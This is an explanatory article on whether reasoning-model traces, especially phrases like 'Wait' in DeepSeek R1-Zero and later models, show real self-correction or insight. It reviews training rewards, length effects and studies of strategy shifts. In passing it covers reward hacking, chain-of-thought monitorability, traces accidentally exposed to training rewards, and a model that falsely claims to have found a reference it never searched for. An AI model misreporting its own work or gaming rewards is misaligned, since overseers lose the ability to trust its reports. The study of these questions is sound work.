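# Reading AI reasoning traces as evidence of insight

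## Reasoning traces, self-correction and what is meant by insight

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned during training to write working text before it answers. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. On a hard mathematics problem it can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it often reads like a person thinking aloud. The model sets up an equation, works a few lines, then writes something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate" and starts again. Such a phrase might mark the moment when the model detected a mistake, as readers easily assume, or it might be a habit of style, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

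OpenAI introduced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in 2024, but kept its traces private. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with its weights and traces open, which is why so much of the research on traces concerns R1, its forerunner R1-Zero and smaller models built from them. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) list this access first among their reasons for studying R1. They call its traces "thoughts", but say in a footnote that they are not claiming any likeness to human thoughts.

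Users do not always see a model's reasoning trace. Some products show only a summary of it, and R1, which does display its trace, follows it with a tidied solution. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, includes the prompt DeepSeek used to produce training examples of such solutions. In it, DeepSeek tells another model to add no new reasoning steps and to avoid colloquial language. A rewrite under those rules will tend to lose every "Wait", and a summariser with looser rules could add one that was not in the trace, so anyone studying self-correction needs the raw trace.

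### How a model writes a trace

The model receives the question and any text that already follows it, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. Repeating this thousands of times produces the trace. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) writes each step as drawing a token a_t from π(a_t | a_<t, q), the model's distribution given the question q and all the earlier tokens.

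A model produces "Wait" in a trace the same way it produces "therefore" or "7". No separate checker inserts the word on finding a fault, though the model's own computation may well include something that tracks faults. Once written, the word becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Second thoughts tend to follow "Wait" in ordinary writing, so the word should make a second look more likely whether or not anything had gone wrong. Since tokens are usually sampled randomly, the same model can write "Wait" on one attempt at a problem and continue without it on the next.

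The network computes the probabilities by turning each token into a list of numbers, which its layers transform repeatedly, mixing in information from earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The trace does not record them, only the token produced at the end of each pass. Later passes can use the activations of earlier tokens as well as the words, so the written text is not the only way one step of the work can affect the next.

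A model's internal computation can differ from its written trace in ways a reader could not guess. In *Understanding Aha Moments*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of small models trained on R1's output. Easy and hard puzzles looked clearly different in the early layers but less so in the deeper ones, whereas in ordinary models the difference usually sharpens with depth. Models can also do some reasoning without a trace. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better base models (models trained only to predict text, not on instructions or rewards) and some changes of architecture improve the reasoning models do without written working.

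### What training rewards

R1-Zero is the cleanest case to learn from, because DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no human-written examples of reasoning in between. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure. For each question the model writes a group of attempts. A program compares each final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each attempt then gets a score, its advantage, relative to its group:

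A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts and four are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the four correct attempts slightly more probable and the text of the other twelve slightly less so. A cap limits how much one update can change these probabilities, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy. If all sixteen attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question.

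The advantage is one number for the whole attempt, so it doesn't distinguish the lines that led to the answer from those that didn't. In a correct attempt, a "Wait" that led nowhere gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for Nature, emphasizes in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that if an attempt goes through three dead ends before reaching the right answer, training rewards the dead ends too.

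Such training may still teach real checking. If attempts that contain real checks end in correct answers more often, then over many thousands of groups the reward will favour checking. But it will also reinforce any phrase that merely tends to appear in successful attempts, and an observer cannot tell from the reward alone whether the model learned to check or only to use such phrases.

DeepSeek had practical reasons for leaving the middle of the text ungraded. A program can easily check a number against a reference answer, but judging an argument is hard, which is why DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions. A second neural network could grade the responses, but the model being trained may learn to score well without reasoning better, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek decided against a neural grader for R1-Zero because of that risk and the computing resources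 required. It did add a second reward, for format, which required the model to put its working between two markers. The instructions in every training question asked for a reasoning process and then an answer, but DeepSeek deliberately did not ask for reflection.

The trace usually isn't graded, but some training methods reward individual steps. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, because R1-Zero had tended to mix Chinese and English. Traces can also be graded by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function in training Claude Mythos, and that the error also affected two other models.

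Before R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's traces in a natural, conversational style, used those to prompt a language model to rewrite more, and trained R1 on the result. As a result, R1's traces often use "I", whereas R1-Zero's more often used "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek's Nature supplement says the aim was mainly to make the product pleasant to use, and warns that the style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users". R1-Zero was not trained on rewritten traces, so its traces seemed the better evidence when one of them contained something that looked like insight.

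### The "aha moment"

During its reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its responses grew much longer. To illustrate what the model had learned, DeepSeek-AI printed part of a trace by an intermediate version. The task was to find, for a > 1, the sum of the real solutions of

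√(a − √(a + x)) = x

The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and gets a fourth-degree equation, x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. The printed text then skips some lines. When it resumes, the model writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The excerpt ends after the model proposes to re-evaluate step by step, restates the original equation, squares both sides and notes that it could square them again.

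In its report, DeepSeek concluded from this that the model had learned to give a problem more thinking time by reconsidering its first approach, and that behaviours such as reflection had arisen spontaneously, without anyone programming them. The caption says the model "learns to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone", and the text describes the episode as an aha moment for the researchers too. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek later toned down the anthropomorphic descriptions in response to the Nature reviewers. The claim of spontaneity is also in doubt, because other teams have found self-reflection in such models before reinforcement learning had begun to change them.

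The excerpt contains no answer, so it does not show that the change of course led to a correct one. It hardly shows a change of course. This is easy to check because the problem is an old one. Bogomolny's *An Equation in Radicals* traces it to the 1981 American High School Mathematics Examination and gives three solutions. The correct answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2.

Squaring twice is the obvious opening, and it leads somewhere awkward. The four roots of the fourth-degree equation add up to 0, but squaring has let in roots that do not solve the original. With a = 3, for instance, the four roots are 1, −2 and (1 ± √13)/2, and only x = 1 satisfies the equation as first stated. A solver therefore needs a way to split the fourth-degree equation or to avoid it. One way is to stop treating x as the unknown. Read as an equation in a, the same expression is only quadratic:

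a² − (2x² + 1)a + (x⁴ − x) = 0

The quadratic formula gives a = x² + x + 1 or a = x² − x. The worked solution on Art of Problem Solving's *1981 AHSME Problems/Problem 29* rules out the second case and gets the answer from the first. In his other solution, Bogomolny squares only once, then adds x to both sides, after which a common factor cancels and leaves √(a + x) = x + 1. He calls that step "insightful and crucial".

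Comparison with these solutions shows that the printed algebra before the "Wait" is correct and had already reached an expression that a single regrouping would have taken further. The printed text after the "Wait" goes back to the start and repeats the same first move. The model may have found the regrouping a page later, or the omitted lines may have contained a real error that it had just caught. The excerpt doesn't rule out either possibility, but it shows only an announcement followed by a restart.

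### Insight, and four things "Wait" could mean

In the classical psychological account, which d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trace to Wolfgang Köhler and Karl Duncker, insight is an abrupt restructuring of a problem that makes a solution possible. Köhler's standard example, from 1921, is of chimpanzees that stacked boxes to reach bananas, having come to see the boxes as something to climb on. Stellan Ohlsson's later theory of representational change also emphasizes how the solver represents the problem. Treating *a* as the unknown in DeepSeek's equation is a small but fair example, because it leaves the equation unchanged but turns the problem into one that any student can finish.

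On this definition neither the feeling of "aha" nor the announcement of it is insight. People can have the feeling and be wrong, and a solver can restructure a problem without remarking on it. (How reliable the feeling is in people is a matter for experiments.)

A reader who meets "Wait" in a trace may draw any of four conclusions, often without noticing which:

1. The model has found an error.
2. The model has changed its strategy.
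3. The change makes the answer more likely to be right.
4. The model understands the problem.

Claims that a model found an error, changed strategy, benefited from the change or understood the problem need different evidence, and none of them guarantees the next. Supporting the first requires identifying the error, which may be an arithmetic slip that the model fixes without changing its plan. A change of strategy requires a different method after the phrase that signals a rethink than before it, and the printed lines of the R1-Zero trace don't show one. Judging whether the change helps requires comparing success rates with and without it, because even when a trace ends in the right answer, the old approach might have reached it too. Understanding, on most accounts, would have to show up beyond the one trace, for example in how the model handles an equation altered so that the familiar trick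 no longer applies.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro build part of this separation into a formal definition. They save copies of a model at intervals during training and test each copy many times on the same problems. A copy has an "Aha!" moment on a problem if three conditions hold. All earlier copies mostly failed on it. Those earlier copies also rarely changed strategy partway through a trace. And in the current copy, the traces that do contain a change of strategy are correct more often, by some set margin, than its traces on that problem overall. The last condition is what keeps a mere shift from counting as a gain. It also means that no single trace can qualify, however striking, since the definition compares groups of traces. It is still a behavioural test: a shift can pay off for reasons that have nothing to do with restructuring, such as the plain benefit of a second try.

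### How much a phrase is worth as evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly "Wait" suggests that a trace contains an insight. It is how much more often "Wait" appears in traces with an insight than in traces without one. Multiplying the odds one held before seeing "Wait" by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterward.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 traces contain a real insight, and some phrase appears in 60% of those 20 and 50% of the other 80. The likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2. The phrase appears in 12 insightful traces and 40 others, so a trace that contains it has a 12 in 52 chance of being insightful, or about 23%, compared with 20% for a trace picked at random. The phrase is therefore almost no evidence of insight, even though it appears in most of the insightful traces.

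If the phrase appeared in only 5% of the other traces, the ratio would be 12 and the chance of insight would rise to 75%. The change comes entirely from how often the phrase appears in traces without insight, which are rarely published. An example like DeepSeek's cannot supply that rate. If the ratio is below 1, the phrase is evidence against insight. The ratio can also differ between models and between claims. "Wait" could be decent evidence that a model is about to change strategy but poor evidence that the change will help. Training a model on traces edited to include reflection, as DeepSeek did with R1, could push the ratio towards 1, because the phrase would then appear whether or not there was anything to reflect on.

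Getting from the word to the insight takes a chain of inferences, and each link can fail while the others hold:

1. The phrase has to come from something happening in the problem at hand, and not just from a habit picked up from human text or from training.
2. A change of course has to make a correct answer more likely.
3. Something relevant has to change in the model's activations at about the point where the text changes.
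4. The reasons given in the trace have to be the ones that produced the answer.
5. The written steps have to affect the answer, so that altering them would alter it.
6. The reader has to be responding to what the trace contains, and not filling it in from experience of how people think.

Whether a trace can be evidence of understanding is a further, partly philosophical question. The answer and the design of any fair test for insight in a given model both depend on how many of these links hold.

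## How phrases such as "Wait" get into a trace

A language model can acquire the habit of writing "Wait" at several stages of training. Developers first pretrain it on a vast body of text, much of it from the web, where people often interrupt themselves. Many then add mid-training, a shorter stage on selected material such as mathematics, code and worked solutions. They then use reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on traces that another reasoning model wrote (called distillation), or both. DeepSeek credited R1-Zero's self-correction to reinforcement learning, and the obvious test is to check whether the model already corrected itself before that stage.

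A model's checking of its work and its use of the word "Wait" can each occur without the other. Some studies measured checking and others counted the word, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (February 2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues gave several small base models 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They sampled eight answers to each problem at each of ten temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is), or 40,000 answers per model. Models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math families wrote phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again", but Llama-3.1-8B did not. The team described this as an aha moment at "epoch 0", before any reinforcement learning. They left "wait" off their list of words that signal reconsideration because a base model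 may write it without reconsidering anything.

Some of these second thoughts confirmed a right answer or corrected a wrong one, but many made a right answer wrong or repeated without making progress. Liu and colleagues call the last two kinds "superficial self-reflection". In one example, the model correctly found x = 12, then introduced a wrong x = 4 on review. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the self-reflection words appeared in answers that ended up wrong. Hard questions would produce both more second thoughts and more wrong answers, however, which weakens this as evidence that self-reflection is unhelpful.

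None of these models was DeepSeek-V3-Base, the one DeepSeek had started from. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, March 2025) tested that model on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's own prompt. The researchers combined a strict word list with an LLM judge (a language model that labels another model's text) to identify questions where the model showed self-reflection, and found what they call "a decent amount" of it. One answer, about Pascal's triangle, contains the stage direction "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking." Mathematics textbooks rarely contain stage directions, so this most likely comes from informal writing online.

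R1-Zero corrected itself in words more often than its base model did. To see whether self-reflection went with better answers, Liu and colleagues took the questions that had drawn at least one answer containing it and sampled 100 answers to each. They then compared answers with and without self-reflection on the same question, which removes most of the effect of question difficulty. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than the others. They add that self-reflection might still have helped during training by leading the model to try more things.

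The ability to recover from a mistake also seems to grow gradually during pretraining. Researchers at Essential AI tested this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), using 40 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the open model family OLMo-2. They took worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge and planted small errors that led to a wrong answer. Then they added "Wait," at the end and had each checkpoint continue. Of the 240 pairs of a checkpoint and one of the six datasets, 231 had at least one recovery. One recovery is an easy standard to meet, but accuracy also rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute (average correlation 0.76).

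Checkpoints found it harder to recover from their own errors. They recovered at least once in 154 of the 240 pairs, and the correlation between accuracy and compute ranged from only 0.09 to 0.69 across the datasets. These datasets contained only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed, so they were bound to be difficult.

In all these tests the "Wait," came from the researchers, so the results show what a partly trained model can do once the word is there. They do not show that it would write the word unprompted. A further test makes the word's contribution clearer. On a set of grade-school word problems, the researchers compared "Wait," with adding nothing and with adding "Wait, I made a mistake". The results for the plain "Wait," fitted a simple mixture:

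accuracy with "Wait," = e × B + (1 − e) × A

Here e is the share of continuations that acknowledged an error, B is the accuracy with "Wait, I made a mistake", and A is the share of problems solved with nothing added and no error acknowledged. When the continuation after "Wait" acknowledged an error, the model did about as well as it did with "Wait, I made a mistake", and otherwise adding "Wait" made little difference.

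### Where the word itself comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented* (October 2026), Kou, Hou and colleagues traced the word "wait" and mostly left the behaviour aside. They sampled answers to MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, from 120 finished models and from intermediate checkpoints where developers had released them. For each model and checkpoint, they counted how often "wait" appeared, in any spelling, per 1,000 tokens. They treated a rate below 0.05, or one in 20,000 tokens, as near absence.

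Two model families show the pattern best. OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, so readers can track the use of "Wait" as a single model is trained. Several teams used different methods to build reasoning models from Qwen2.5-32B, so readers can compare those methods on the same base model.

| Model | Latest training | MATH-500 accuracy | "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
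| OLMo-3 7B | pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| OLMo-3 7B | mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, finished base | third stage | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | reinforcement learning on the base | 84.9% | 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | pretraining | 35.8% | under 0.01 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning on the base | 91.4% | under 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | fine-tuning on R1's output | 89.5% | 3.25 |
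| QwQ-32B | undisclosed starting data, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |

In OLMo-3, "wait" became about a hundred times more frequent during mid-training. The data for that stage included reasoning traces, so the "base" model had learned from traces before its reinforcement learning began. Kou and colleagues can trace the increase to this stage but not to particular documents. A panel of annotators, working blind, judged 15 of 27 occurrences from the mid-training checkpoint to be real reconsiderations.

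In the more striking Qwen2.5-32B rows, reinforcement learning alone took Open-Reasoner-Zero to 91.4%, with four occurrences of "wait" in almost 2.4 million tokens. The base model scored only 10.8% with Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompt, so some of the gain comes from adapting to the prompt. Fine-tuning the same base model on R1's output gave slightly lower accuracy and thousands of times as many "waits".

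Kou and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider comparison. Across 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models without the word "wait", accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but use of the word stayed below the threshold in 17 of them. They found no substitute, such as "hmm" or "hold on", in its place. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on traces, which also started without the word, came to use it, at a median rate of 3.54. The other model often opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

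The word emerged in only one run, which trained Qwen3-4B with a recipe called General-Reasoner. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in sentences such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." With the same recipe, the larger Qwen3-14B stayed just under the threshold. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the smaller base model, since Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data, but they could not confirm that this data contained traces.

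It is uncertain how far this applies to R1-Zero, because the reinforcement learning runs in the comparison used models with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and R1-Zero has 671 billion. The best evidence for R1-Zero is still the March 2025 test of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which showed that the model already used this vocabulary before reinforcement learning. The test did not measure how much more often R1-Zero wrote "wait" than the base model.

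### Checking that grows without the word

Other researchers have seen self-correction increase during reinforcement learning. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models this way and had GPT-4o label behaviors such as verification and backtracking in their answers. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of answers with verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50%. The share changed little in Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, which already did a lot of both before the training.

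The same trained Mistral model is among the 17 runs in which Kou and colleagues found practically no "wait". They counted seven matches in 1.5 million tokens, and the few genuine uses all came after the final answer. The two findings are compatible because a model can check its work without writing "wait". In Zeng and colleagues' example, the model substitutes its solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails, and writes "let's try another possibility". A search for "wait" would miss this passage, which is better evidence of checking than most traces that contain the word.

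These measurements depend heavily on which judge labels the sentences. Kou and colleagues tested two LLM judges, neither of them GPT-4o, against expert labels on 60 sentences from OLMo-3. According to one judge, the share of sentences that revise something fell from 26.0% to 12.9% over reinforcement learning. According to the experts, it rose from 1.3% to 15.9%, and the second judge roughly agreed with them. A judge can therefore get even the direction of change wrong, so the exact percentages for Mistral are somewhat doubtful. But the experts' labels, though few, support the view that reinforcement learning makes models revise more.

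*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim of emergence, based on the largest model. The team applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. They report that the model began to verify its results and try alternative methods without any reward for doing so, whereas their 104-billion-parameter model had needed a specially designed reward for verification. If that holds up, results from small models understate what reinforcement learning can bring out. However, the evidence is mostly a handful of printed traces, and Kou and colleagues point out that the report does not say how often the base model already wrote "Wait". Without that figure, readers can't tell whether training created the habit or amplified an existing one.

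Tang and colleagues attribute their model's informal asides to forum discussions in the pretraining data, not to reinforcement learning. The model writes "brain fart" when it flags a possible error and "nailed it" when it accepts a result. Another of their examples shows that a borrowed phrase may not describe anything the model did. Asked how many triangles a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal contains, the model gives up on counting, guesses 20, and then supports the guess with "I found a reference to a similar problem", although the report describes no search tool. The correct answer is 110, because any two of the 11 grid points on the diagonal fix one triangle on each side of it.

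The team also measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem succeeded. This figure rose early in training and then levelled off, while the success rate of single attempts kept climbing. They take this to mean that reinforcement learning first brings out methods already latent in the base model and then makes the model use them more reliably. On that reading, "emergence" is a fair word for what an observer sees during training, although the methods themselves are not new.

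### Why longer answers need not contain more thought

R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, and many readers took the length as a further sign that it was learning to reconsider. Part of the growth may come from the arithmetic of the training algorithm. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), starts from the advantage A_i described earlier. Liu and colleagues point to the next step. GRPO divides the advantage by the number of tokens in the attempt, |o_i|, so that each token is pushed up or down with weight

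A_i / |o_i|

Each wrong attempt in the earlier example had an advantage of about −0.58. Each token gets a weight of about −0.0012 in a wrong answer of 500 tokens, and about −0.00012 in one of 5,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages each token of the short wrong answer ten times as strongly. Over many updates, long wrong answers become more probable relative to short ones, even though they are no better.

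For correct answers, the division by length favors short ones, which get more reinforcement per token than long ones. Training therefore tends to make correct answers shorter and wrong answers longer. On questions the model mostly fails, the longer wrong answers can easily outweigh the shorter correct ones and raise the average length.

Liu and colleagues tested this with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions. In a small Qwen2.5 model, answers under ordinary GRPO kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this growth and made wrong answers much shorter with no loss of accuracy. The team also found the division by length in all five open-source implementations they inspected of PPO, an older algorithm.

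Tang and colleagues, who worked at trillion-parameter scale, found nearly the opposite in tests on their smaller model: dividing by length kept answer length flat, and weighting all tokens equally made answers grow longer. Their recipe differs in other ways (it gives improbable tokens more influence, for example), so both findings may be right for their own settings. It is safe to infer that a weighting choice with no bearing on reasoning can greatly change the length of a trace, and that the rest of the recipe affects whether the trace gets longer or shorter.

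Tang and colleagues have more direct evidence that answers can get longer without getting better. The model's answers kept lengthening even on easy questions that it already answered correctly at the first attempt. Doubling the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but barely improved the reward.

The number of self-correction words does not reliably track response length. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its responses first got shorter and then longer, but the number of self-correction words did not follow the same pattern. In a second experiment, on an arithmetic puzzle that requires trial and error, they could explain why length fell and then rose. The model got a small reward for a properly formatted answer and a large one for a correct answer. For the first 88 steps, it mainly learned to stop in time and format its answer,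 which eliminated long failed responses. It then began to earn the larger reward by retrying more, which increased both useful and useless retries.

### What reinforcement learning does with a borrowed word

Once a model produces the word "wait", the training recipe has a large effect on how often it appears. In the OLMo-3 run that Kou and colleagues followed, its rate rose from about 5 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17 and ended near 12. When they trained the same base model with their own recipe, which lacked the usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, the rate fell slightly.

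They also taught a small Qwen model to write "wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After they applied their reinforcement learning recipe, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" did not appear once in three million tokens. A rerun with a higher length limit ruled out the explanation that training had merely cut long answers. In that model, at least, the word was not helping to earn reward.

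In OLMo-3, "Wait" became more common during reinforcement learning, and its form changed too. The share of occurrences written as "Wait," with a comma fell from 88.9% at the start to 37.5% at the end, while doubled forms such as "Wait, wait" nearly doubled in frequency. On one problem that the model solved both before and after this training, the count of "Wait" rose from 10 to 36. The earlier trace has "Wait, is that correct?", while the later one has "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which doesn't question anything.

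In a test by Kou and colleagues, "wait" became a better indicator of an error after reinforcement learning, although they had predicted, as the examples above would suggest, that the word would lose its meaning. They gave the model the opening steps of a solution, either all correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47.1% of the openings with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%, so the likelihood ratio rose from about 2.4 to 2.9.

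A ratio of 2.9 is modest evidence. If one step in ten contained an error, a "wait" after a step would raise the chance of an error there from 10% to about 24%, so about three in four would still follow a correct step. The figure applies only to this checkpoint and to inserted arithmetic slips. Reinforcement learning changed the rate and reliability of such words much less in a sister model that had supervised fine-tuning first.

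OLMo-3 learned the word "wait" from its training data, and reinforcement learning then tied it more closely to actual errors. People also learn the word from others, and they can still use it to report something they have just noticed. Finding the phrase in a base model, or in the traces a model learned from, therefore does not show that a later use of it is empty. Even if reinforcement learning had produced the phrase from nothing, that would not prove insight, because the reward also reinforces words that serve no purpose.

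## Whether a change of course makes the answer more likely to be right

When a "Wait" follows a real error, the model may fix the error, but it may also abandon a sound plan or make a new mistake while checking. In the largest direct test of whether changing course helps, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro collected more than a million traces, nearly all from small models, and compared those that contain a reasoning shift (a point where the model drops one strategy for another) with those that don't. They found shifts in 6.31% of traces. In the smallest model, which supplied most of the data, traces with a shift ended in a right answer 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for traces without one.

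The paper concludes that shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and not a way for models to correct themselves. Its data support the narrower claim that a shift doesn't indicate a right answer in these models. But most of the gap between 2.57% and 16.44% has little to do with how a shift affects a trace.

### How the study worked

The models worked on three tasks whose answers a program can check: the 500 mathematics problems of MATH-500, 130 cryptic crossword clues, and 500 boards of Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle in which the player frees a car from a crowded grid. Cryptic clues suit the question well because the solver has to stop reading the clue as an ordinary phrase. For example, "Shoe liner at home on fish" gives INSOLE, from IN ("at home") and SOLE (a fish).

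d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on each task with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. They trained two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on mathematics only. They saved a checkpoint every 50 training steps, and had each one attempt every test problem eight times at each of four temperatures between 0 and 0.7.

To find the shifts, a program first searched each trace for phrases such as "wait", "actually" or "scratch that". If it found one, GPT-4o judged whether the text that followed materially revised the earlier work, for instance by rejecting a hypothesis, switching method or resolving a contradiction. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. This method counts some corrections that fall short of a new strategy, and it misses any change of strategy the model makes without comment. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18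 of 20 test traces.

### "Aha!" moments under the formal definition

By the formal definition, an "Aha!" moment requires earlier failures, few earlier shifts, and higher accuracy in the attempts that now contain a shift. For a problem q and a checkpoint k, the three conditions are:

P_i(correct | q) < δ₁ for every earlier checkpoint i

P_i(shift | q) < δ₂ for every earlier checkpoint i

P_k(correct | q, shift) − P_k(correct | q) > δ₃

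The three δs are thresholds that the researchers choose. Each probability is an estimate from only eight attempts.

Few cases qualify in the results d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reported on a July 2026 conference poster. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B at temperature 0.7 and counted any gain as meeting the third condition. Under the strictest setting, which allows no successes or shifts at earlier checkpoints, 0.45% of problem-checkpoint pairs qualify. Allowing up to two of each in eight attempts raises this to 2.80%.

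The true rates are probably lower still. The paper's figures imply that only about 330 traces at that temperature both contained a shift and ended correctly. Every "Aha!" moment needs at least one such trace, so no more than about 1.5% of the 22,600 pairs could qualify. The higher figures at the looser settings suggest that the third condition was not always applied in the count.

Some of the cases that do qualify may be luck. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro print two mathematical examples. In each, only one of eight attempts contained a shift, and that attempt was also the only correct one, which counts as a gain of 87.5 points. But if one shift and one success fell at random among eight attempts, they would coincide one time in eight.

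One example asks for the smallest value of 1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d when the four positive numbers add up to 1. The model's first approach gives infinity, and it then switches to the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which is a real change of method. The other example gives arccos x + arccos 2x + arccos 3x = π and asks for a cubic equation that x satisfies and the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The model tries x = 0, sees that this fails, and says it will consider other values. The answer printed with the trace is −1/27, but the correct answer is 27, since the cubic is 12x³ + 14x² − 1 = 0. The grader may therefore have credited a wrong answer.

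### Most shifts come from a puzzle the model cannot solve

The comparison between 2.57% and 16.44% includes every shift, even those that don't meet the formal definition, and combines three very different tasks. The trace counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Task (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | Traces | Traces with a shift | Correct with a shift | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 83,200 | about 1,000 (1.2%) | 20.1% | 9.6% |
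| Mathematics | 320,000 | about 8,500 (2.6%) | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | about 45,800 (14.3%) | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| All | 723,200 | about 55,300 (7.6%) | 2.57% | 16.44% |

The model solved about 75 of its 320,000 Rush Hour attempts. Rush Hour attempts make up 83% of the traces with a shift and 41% of the traces without one. Pooling the traces therefore compares a group made up mostly of puzzles the model almost never solved with a group that contains far more mathematics.

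If shifts made no difference within any task, traces with a shift would still be right only 5.2% of the time, because most of them are attempts at Rush Hour. By this estimate, the mix of tasks accounts for 11.2 points of the 13.9-point gap, or about four-fifths.

The share of the gap explained by task mix depends on which group's mix is used for the weights. If the traces with a shift had the same mix of tasks as the other traces, their accuracy would be 9.2%, and the difference in mix would account for just under half of the gap. This calculation gives more weight to mathematics, where shifts look worst. Both calculations are reasonable, and under either, the pooled figures greatly overstate how much worse a trace with a shift does on a given task.

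The overall shift rate of 6.31% has the same problem, because about seven in ten of the shifts come from Rush Hour. In mathematics, the rate was 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 2.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 5.0% for Llama.

### Attempts at the same problem

In mathematics there is still a gap of 18 points. Some of it must come from difficulty, since hard problems lead to more changes of plan and more wrong answers. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro account for this with a regression that has a separate term for each problem, which in effect compares attempts at the same problem. The gap then shrinks to about 8 points. In Qwen2.5-7B it falls from 38 points to 8, and in Llama from 18 to 5.

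In crosswords, traces with a shift were 10.5 points more accurate in the raw comparison. With the clue held fixed, the advantage is about 3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The difference also varies greatly with temperature. At 0 and 0.05, traces with a shift were more than 25 points more accurate, and at 0.7 they were 4.5 points less accurate. These figures are based on about a thousand traces from 130 clues, and at temperature 0 a model's eight attempts at a clue should be nearly identical, so there are far fewer independent cases than traces. Another table in the paper, for the same number of crossword traces, shows a raw difference of 6.2 points in the opposite direction. Unfortunately, the crossword results are too unstable to support a conclusion, and crosswords are the task closest to the psychologists' idea of insight.

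The remaining 8 points in mathematics do not show that shifts do harm. A model is more likely to change course when an attempt is already going badly, and holding the problem fixed does not remove that difference between attempts. An invented example shows how misleading it can be. A model makes 100 attempts at one problem:

- In 80 attempts the first approach is sound. The model never shifts, and 72 of these attempts end correctly.
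- In 10 attempts the first approach is faulty and the model continues with it. None ends correctly.
- In 10 attempts the first approach is faulty and the model shifts. Three end correctly.

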